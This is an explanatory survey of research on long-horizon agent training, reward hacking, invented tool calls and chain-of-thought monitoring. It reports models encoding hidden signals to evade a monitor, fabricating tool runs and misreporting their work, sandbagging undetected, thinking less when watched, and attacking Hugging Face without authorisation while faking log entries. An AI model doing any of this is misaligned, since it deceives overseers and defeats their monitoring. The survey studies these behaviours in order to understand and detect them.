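In a second experiment, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the rewrite. In one example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its decisions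 became more accurate than cash flow alone would allow, while the model trained with MONA stayed at about 70%.

The monitor may not have caused the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still used the hidden signal. They suspect that the original model already tended not to mention nationality.

Both experiments are a problem for the view that only interaction counts. In the loan task, the model wrote a text and then read it, and the hack required no other change in the world. The results fit the view about span much better, because both methods used the same two steps and rewards and differed only in whether the second reward could affect the first step.

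In a further test, the researchers kept the one-step training but based the approval on the loan decision that a frozen copy of the model made from the rewrite, so the reward for that step depended on a later outcome. The model again learned to pass on the nationality.

These experiments measured reward hacking in tasks built to make it easy to observe. They didn't test whether the models held on to goals elsewhere. MONA also doesn't prevent a hack that fits into one step, such as code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. If a model already has a goal of its own, MONA removes only the training incentive to pursue it over many steps.

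Carlsmith deliberately leaves predicted consequences out of the incentivized episode, so MONA's episode lasts only one step, even if the overseer is thinking about profits in three years. But he also warns that rewarding a model for apparent long-term usefulness may give it long-term goals. An overseer who can't tell whether a profitable plan is harmful might reinforce a harmful one. MONA therefore removes one way that training can produce long-term goals, but may leave this one.

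### A response with forty calls

Farquhar and colleagues say that a step ends with a reward, or with a response from the environment that the model could take into account. By this definition, a response with 40 successive tool calls and a final answer has 41 steps. But a developer who uses MONA can group these steps into larger ones:

| Where the developer ends a step | Judgements needed | Longest plan that one judgement covers |
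|---|---|---|
| After each call, and after the answer | 41 | One stretch of thinking and its call |
| After every tenth call, with the answer in the last group | 4 | Ten calls, plus the answer in the last group |
| After the answer | 1 | The whole response |

In the last case, MONA would no longer stop a hack that begins with the first call and earns its reward at the fortieth. The overseer would see all 40 results before judging the response, so the method would be close to ordinary outcome training. Many developers who give one advantage to a whole response have in effect chosen this option, though without MONA's approval rule.

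Judging every call is safer but may make the agent less capable. For agents that use computers, a comment on the MONA blog post suggests steps of perhaps 100 small actions, such as clicks. It also recommends showing the overseer the immediate result of each step, which would catch many simple mistakes. The paper's general rule is that a step should be too small for the model to do anything unacceptably dangerous within it. Limiting the number of calls in a step does not ensure this, because one call can make many changes.

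The developer can also choose something in between, by letting rewards reach a fixed number of steps back. With M as that number, the model at step i is trained on

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + … + γᴹrᵢ₊ₘ + approvalᵢ₊ₘ₊₁

If M is 5, the reward for the 17th call can affect the 12th call but not the 11th. Farquhar and colleagues tried different horizons in a small grid game. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can earn more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two boxes. A longer horizon made this hack more likely, but it also helped the agent complete the task when the approval was unreliable.

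*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures for this game from the original researchers' data. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to the hack 91.5% of the time, and MONA with a perfect overseer never did. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best agent still never used the hack, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Much of this gap may be due to training for only 1,536 steps instead of about a million.

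A step can also end in the middle of a thought. Another comment on the blog post proposes applying MONA to reasoning models by having an overseer choose between possible next steps in the chain of thought. The overseer would prefer several steps that a person can follow to one leap that nobody understands, even if the leap is correct. Tool calls are convenient places to divide a response, but developers can divide it wherever they are willing to give a reward.

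### Training on longer runs

In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to imitate DeepSeek-V3.2's work on a command line, cutting off the training examples after 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. The trained agent then made eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench. A "recovery" is a success in which something went wrong and the agent fixed it.

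| Cutoff (tokens) | Training time (hours) | Successes | Recoveries | Recoveries as a share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10.2 | 78 | 61 | 78% |
| 8,000 | 21.7 | 97 | 72 | 74% |
| 12,000 | 35.4 | 111 | 82 | 74% |
| 16,000 | 50.8 | 110 | 83 | 75% |

Dang and colleagues conclude that short examples make an agent stop too early and very long ones make it persist too much. When the cutoff rose from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens, the average successful run grew from 10.8 to 12.7 rounds, but the number of successes barely changed.

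The results are weaker evidence about persistence than this suggests. Recoveries became more common mainly because successes did, and they made up the largest share of successes with the shortest examples. A longer cutoff also gave the agent more text to learn from. Tokens and actions increased together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The agent also learned by imitation, without reward for distant outcomes.

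Shen and colleagues' experiments come closer, because they varied the step limit during training on rewarded outcomes. An agent trained with a limit of 5 steps often stopped too early, even when it was later given many more steps. With a limit of 20, the agent at first learned to associate going back and clicking random links with success, and became more reliable after several rounds of training.

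Gradually raising the limit also changed what the agent did after a setback. Before it had enough steps to learn to try other apple pie recipes, the agent kept returning to the first one it had found. This is good evidence that the interaction length allowed in training affects how an agent persists with a task. It is little evidence of whether the agent would persist against its user's wishes, which the researchers didn't test. They also didn't hold the amount of thinking constant.

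Studies of goal drift come closer to measuring goals. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) define goal drift as an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its original instructions over time. They gave agents competing goals, or had them pursue another goal first as a means to the original one. All the agents drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period under adversarial pressure, although some held to their goals much better than others. The agents seemed to drift partly because they increasingly copied patterns from their context as it grew.

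So an agent can drift from its goal over a long run, the opposite of what the horizon argument might lead one to expect. But Arike and colleagues varied the situations agents worked in, not the length of their training episodes. A drifting agent can also be persistent in an unwanted way, since it may keep pursuing the means when it should have returned to its original goal. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, distinguishes drift from a decline in accuracy and describes compaction as one way drift can happen.

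Reward hacking might also increase with length, because a model can spread a hack over many actions. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes this as likely but leaves it to future work.

### An experiment that would separate the two lengths

None of these experiments varies reasoning length and interaction length separately in training and then measures persistent goals or reward hacking. Such an experiment could start with four copies of one model and the same set of research tasks:

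| | 4 tool calls | 40 tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 thinking tokens | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
| 32,000 thinking tokens | Copy 3 | Copy 4 |

The researchers could vary the number of calls without changing the information by having the search tool return ten documents per call for copies 1 and 3 and one per call for copies 2 and 4. They could control the length of the thinking with targets like those in *INTELLECT-2*, and add delays to the tools so that all four responses take the same amount of time.

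If only interaction counts, copy 2 should become more persistent than copy 1, and copy 3 should not. If thinking is already a search for means to an end, copy 3 should become more persistent too. If only the span of consequences matters, all four copies should be about equally persistent. The researchers could test this last view further by training another four copies, using MONA to judge each step separately, and checking whether they persist less.

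The tests after training would need to distinguish useful persistence, such as trying another search after one fails, from unwanted persistence, such as carrying on after the user has cancelled the task or getting extra permissions in case they help later. The researchers could also test for beyond-episode goals by offering each model a choice between finishing its present task and gaining an advantage in a later one. Carlsmith suggests a similar test but warns that it works best on models that don't yet understand their own training. A model that does could hide its goal by refusing the offer.

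The copies would also have to be about equally good at the tasks, because an agent that knows what to try next will keep going for longer, whatever its goals are.

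## Errors and oversight when reasoning and action are mixed

An experiment on what long responses teach a model would need a reliable record of what the model thought and did. When a model mixes reasoning and tool calls, that record can be wrong or incomplete. The model may describe a call it never made or rely on a misleading result, and its users can often read only part of its reasoning.

### Tool calls that never happened

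Tool results enter the model's context as text, and a model trained on thousands of search results can easily write text that looks like one. The harness only runs calls in the right format, so when the model writes "I checked this in Python" instead of a call, no code runs, but the model can continue as if it had checked.

o3 is the best-known early case. In April 2025, Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a prerelease o3 model*. The version they tested had no code tool, but it often claimed to have run Python code. When users questioned the results, it tended to defend the invented run, and in one conversation it said it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT. One cause the researchers suggested was that o3 could not see its reasoning from earlier turns. If a user asked how it had got a number, it had to guess. Newer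 models that keep their earlier reasoning should be less prone to this particular error.

### The Reasoning Trap

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Reasoning Trap* whether training a model to reason makes it invent tool use more often. Their benchmark has two requests for each of 296 tools, and a model can't fulfil either request without that tool. They test models in two settings, one with no tools and one with a single irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both settings, the model should say that the necessary tool is missing.

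Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the responses. It counted a response as a hallucination if the tested model claimed to have the missing tool, used the irrelevant one, made up a new one or answered the question directly. For example, when asked to look up the Blue Elephant Restaurant with a tool it didn't have, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reported using the tool and gave the address as 123 Delicious St, Foodville.

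Yin and colleagues then trained this model with GRPO on tasks that require tools, once with thinking before each call and once without. They also tried two remedies on the model trained to think first.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hallucinations, no tool (%) | Hallucinations, irrelevant tool (%) | Reward on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Trained without thinking | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
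| Trained with thinking | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| With thinking, plus an instruction | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| With thinking, plus preference training | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

Standard tests would not have revealed the problem. The model trained with thinking followed instructions almost as well as before, and its score on the multi-turn part of BFCL rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase in hallucinations is most closely associated with the reasoning step, because the two training runs were otherwise identical. However, the model that thought first also gained 0.23 in reward, compared with 0.06 for the other model, so some of the extra hallucinations may come from learning the task better, whatever the method. Comparing versions of the two models with the same reward would help separate these explanations.

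In a second experiment, Yin and colleagues trained the original model without tools on GSM8K's school maths problems. Hallucinations rose in both settings as the model's maths improved. They suggest that rewarding confident chains of reasoning teaches a model to fill gaps with plausible content. A simpler possible explanation is that every GSM8K problem has an answer, so the training never rewards a model for saying that it can't find one.

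The pattern held for larger models too:

| Models compared | No tool: ordinary, reasoning (%) | Irrelevant tool: ordinary, reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, two versions | 3.4, 29.4 | 24.0, 32.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 5.1, 8.8 | 46.6, 50.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, two versions | 3.7, 6.1 | 23.3, 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 10.8, 17.6 | 33.8, 42.6 |
| Kimi K2, two versions | 1.0, 4.4 | 15.5, 21.3 |

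The reasoning version did worse in all eight pairs that Yin and colleagues tested, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But most of the gaps are far smaller than in the training experiment. In the no-tool setting, Kimi K2's count rose from about 3 responses to 13, out of 296. That setting is the fairer comparison because both versions received the same one-line prompt. In the setting with an irrelevant tool, all the models were told they needed to call functions, but only the reasoning models were told to think first.

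Yin and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither worked well. The first was an instruction not to use any tool the model hadn't been given, which the model mostly ignored. The second was preference training, which trained the model to prefer admitting that a tool was missing over inventing it, and calling an available tool over refusing. This removed about three-fifths of the increase in hallucinations, but also almost half of the reward the model had gained. Yin and colleagues call this loss unavoidable, but testing two remedies on one 7B model isn't enough to show that.

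They also looked for a cause inside the model. After the maths training, its internal representations of tool requests had changed more than those of maths problems. After the training on tool use, the two had changed by similar amounts, so this drift doesn't clearly explain the invented calls. A simple classifier that read the model's later layers could tell hallucinated responses from correct ones about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so it is too inaccurate to be useful for detecting hallucinations.

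### Errors in newer models

The extra fields that Ronacher found in tool calls by Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, such as "requireUnique", "notes" and "cost", are a milder problem because the model does make the call. Ronacher could not reproduce the error with a fresh request to edit a file. It appeared after the model had read files, diagnosed a problem and written a longer edit, so a short test of each tool could easily miss it.

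Turning thinking off can also cause tool errors. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call as plain text when thinking is off. Claude Haiku 5.5 may skip a call it needs if thinking is off and the developer has asked for output in JSON.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two newer tests of whether models report their tool use honestly. One uses coding tasks chosen to elicit misreporting, such as a false claim to have run a check. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work four times as often as Astra. The other test uses tasks that call for a web search when the search tool is unavailable. Sol failed to mention this in its final message ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without its standard instructions against such deception.

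Astra is the more capable model, so better reasoning does not necessarily lead to more invented tool use. The comparison can't show what caused the difference, because OpenAI changed many parts of training at once.

A developer can also catch invented calls without changing the model by checking each call it reports against the harness's log. This check won't catch a model that misdescribes the result of a real call, but a person or another program can compare the description with the logged result.

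### When a tool result misleads the model

Because a model reasons from everything in its context, text written by strangers can redirect its later steps. If the database in the revenue example had returned another company's average, the model would have calculated a percentage from it and reported the answer just as confidently.

Such a mistake can persist because later steps may rely on the conclusion the model wrote in its thinking without rechecking the tool result. After compaction, the result may no longer be in the context.

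Outside text, such as a web page or an email, may contain instructions meant to mislead the model, which is known as prompt injection. The model should treat this text as information and not as a request from its user, although both reach it in the same stream of tokens.

The risk that a tool result will mislead an agent grows with the number of results it reads, not with the length of its reasoning. If each result has a one in a thousand chance of misleading the agent, independently of the others, an agent that reads 40 results has about a 4% chance of being misled at least once. A model that reasons for 30,000 tokens without tools doesn't face this risk, though errors in its own reasoning can still lead it to a wrong answer.

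The security company Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 attacks of this kind, which covered coding, computer use and other tool use. When attackers had 15 attempts at each scenario, at least one attempt succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's automated test, the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Gray Swan's result is probably the better guide, because OpenAI also uses automated attacks to train its models.

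OpenAI also gave agents a browsing task that included a simulated message board. Posts on the board encouraged them to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs and never followed its instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use.

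### Who can read what

| Part of the response | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| Calls to the developer's tools, and their results | The developer and the provider |
| Full reasoning of an open-weight model | Whoever runs the model |
| Full reasoning of a Claude or OpenAI model | The provider |
| Summary of that reasoning | The developer, if the provider returns one |
| Computation that produces no text | Nobody, at least not directly |

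Anthropic uses a different model to write the summaries of Claude's reasoning, and the number of tokens billed doesn't match the number a developer can see. Several recent Claude models may refuse a request to include their internal reasoning in the answer.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested Astra for OpenAI, found that up to 80% of OpenAI's reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks. An outside developer may therefore have a full log of a model's actions but very little of its reasoning.

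A model's reasoning can reveal intentions that its actions do not. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argues that when a model thinks in human language, an observer can look for an intent to misbehave. The paper also accepts that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed.

OpenAI tests this by having a second model, the monitor, answer questions about what Astra did. The monitor sees only the thinking, only the actions, or both. On average, monitors that could read the thinking did substantially better than those that saw only the actions. But Astra's thinking revealed less than Sol's, mostly because it was shorter and more often empty.

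Two of OpenAI's tests show how much the value of an action log depends on the kind of misbehaviour. In one, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor could read only its thinking. Astra then wrote much less thinking. Some successful attacks contained only tool calls and no thinking, but a monitor that could read the full record caught every attack.

OpenAI told Astra to do badly on coding tasks without being detected. The first layer of OpenAI's monitoring system had the full record but caught only 2.1% of the cases, probably because a deliberate mistake can look just like an honest one.

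Interleaved thinking may make reasoning less revealing. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, says the company tries to reward the outcome of reasoning without supervising the reasoning itself, which leaves the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. But OpenAI does have to supervise many of the model's tool calls and messages to people, and these are increasingly mixed in with the thinking. Pachocki says this blurs the boundary OpenAI is trying to preserve and is one reason the company can rely less on reading the chain of thought.

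The blurring he describes happens in training. A harness can still label every thought and call correctly, but the same model produces both. If training teaches it to word its calls carefully, it may learn to do the same with its thoughts.

Agents can also falsify action logs. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face without authorisation. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, notes that they faked tool calls in their transcripts. A log is reliable only if the agent can't alter the software that keeps it.

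Providers have the most complete view. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, and this monitoring takes significant computing power.

### Recurrent depth in Astra

In early September 2026, the technology publication *The Information* reported that Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, which would let the model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

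An ordinary language model passes each token through a stack of layers once. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that this limits how far the model can reason in a single step. A chain of thought gets around the limit because the model can write down an intermediate result and use it as input for the next step.

A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, reuses some of its layers before it produces the next token:

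layers run per token = layers used once + loops × layers in the loop

Raschka cites Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice for an effective depth of 44. The model produces no text between the two passes. He considers much of the alarm about Astra hype, since looping just reuses layers.

Others were much more worried. Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra than about the precedent. If other companies copied the technique and took it further, models might eventually reason in ways nobody could read.

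Pachocki replied that the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. He agreed that monitoring the chain of thought was becoming harder, but said the reasons did not depend on changes in architecture.

A factor of two may matter more than it sounds. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites earlier experiments in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled a model's time horizon without written reasoning. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which the model succeeds half the time. At that rate, doubling the depth would multiply the horizon by

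2^(ln 2 / ln 1.3) ≈ 6

The number is rough. The experiments had several confounding factors, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

Greenblatt also asked whether OpenAI could easily increase Astra's depth. Published research is mixed on how useful that would be. A small model called Huginn can run 64 loops, but the largest published looped model uses only two. Researchers also disagree on how much hidden computation is too much. One proposal would allow up to 100,000 sequential operations before the model writes readable text, or about 250 passes through GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, objects that limiting depth helps much only if the limit is very low.

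OpenAI's system card does not settle whether the report is true. Neither its description of Astra's training nor its chapter on monitorability mentions recurrent depth, but OpenAI writes that it is "quite confident" that no architectural change explains Astra's greater control over what it writes in its thinking.

The card confirms that Astra can do much more than Sol without written reasoning. On competition maths problems, AISI measured a time horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, but warns that the estimate may be too high if similar problems were in the training data. OpenAI found that this ability and Astra's control over its thinking rose together, but its statement about architecture covers only the control. Pachocki attributes the ability to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, though recurrent depth could also have contributed.

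### What token counts miss

The number of thinking tokens is becoming a less reliable measure of how much a model reasons. A model that runs 44 layers per token makes as many layer passes in 10,000 thinking tokens as one that runs 22 makes in 20,000. In AISI's maths test, both models used no thinking tokens, but Astra could solve much harder problems than the other.

Token counts are still useful for comparing one model's responses if the number of loops stays the same. Comparisons between models should also test what each model can do without writing anything.

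A model's interactions with its tools can still be counted however much it reasons silently, because it can't read a web page or edit a file until it writes a call and the harness runs it. The logged calls and results can be interpreted the same way for a looped model as for an ordinary one.
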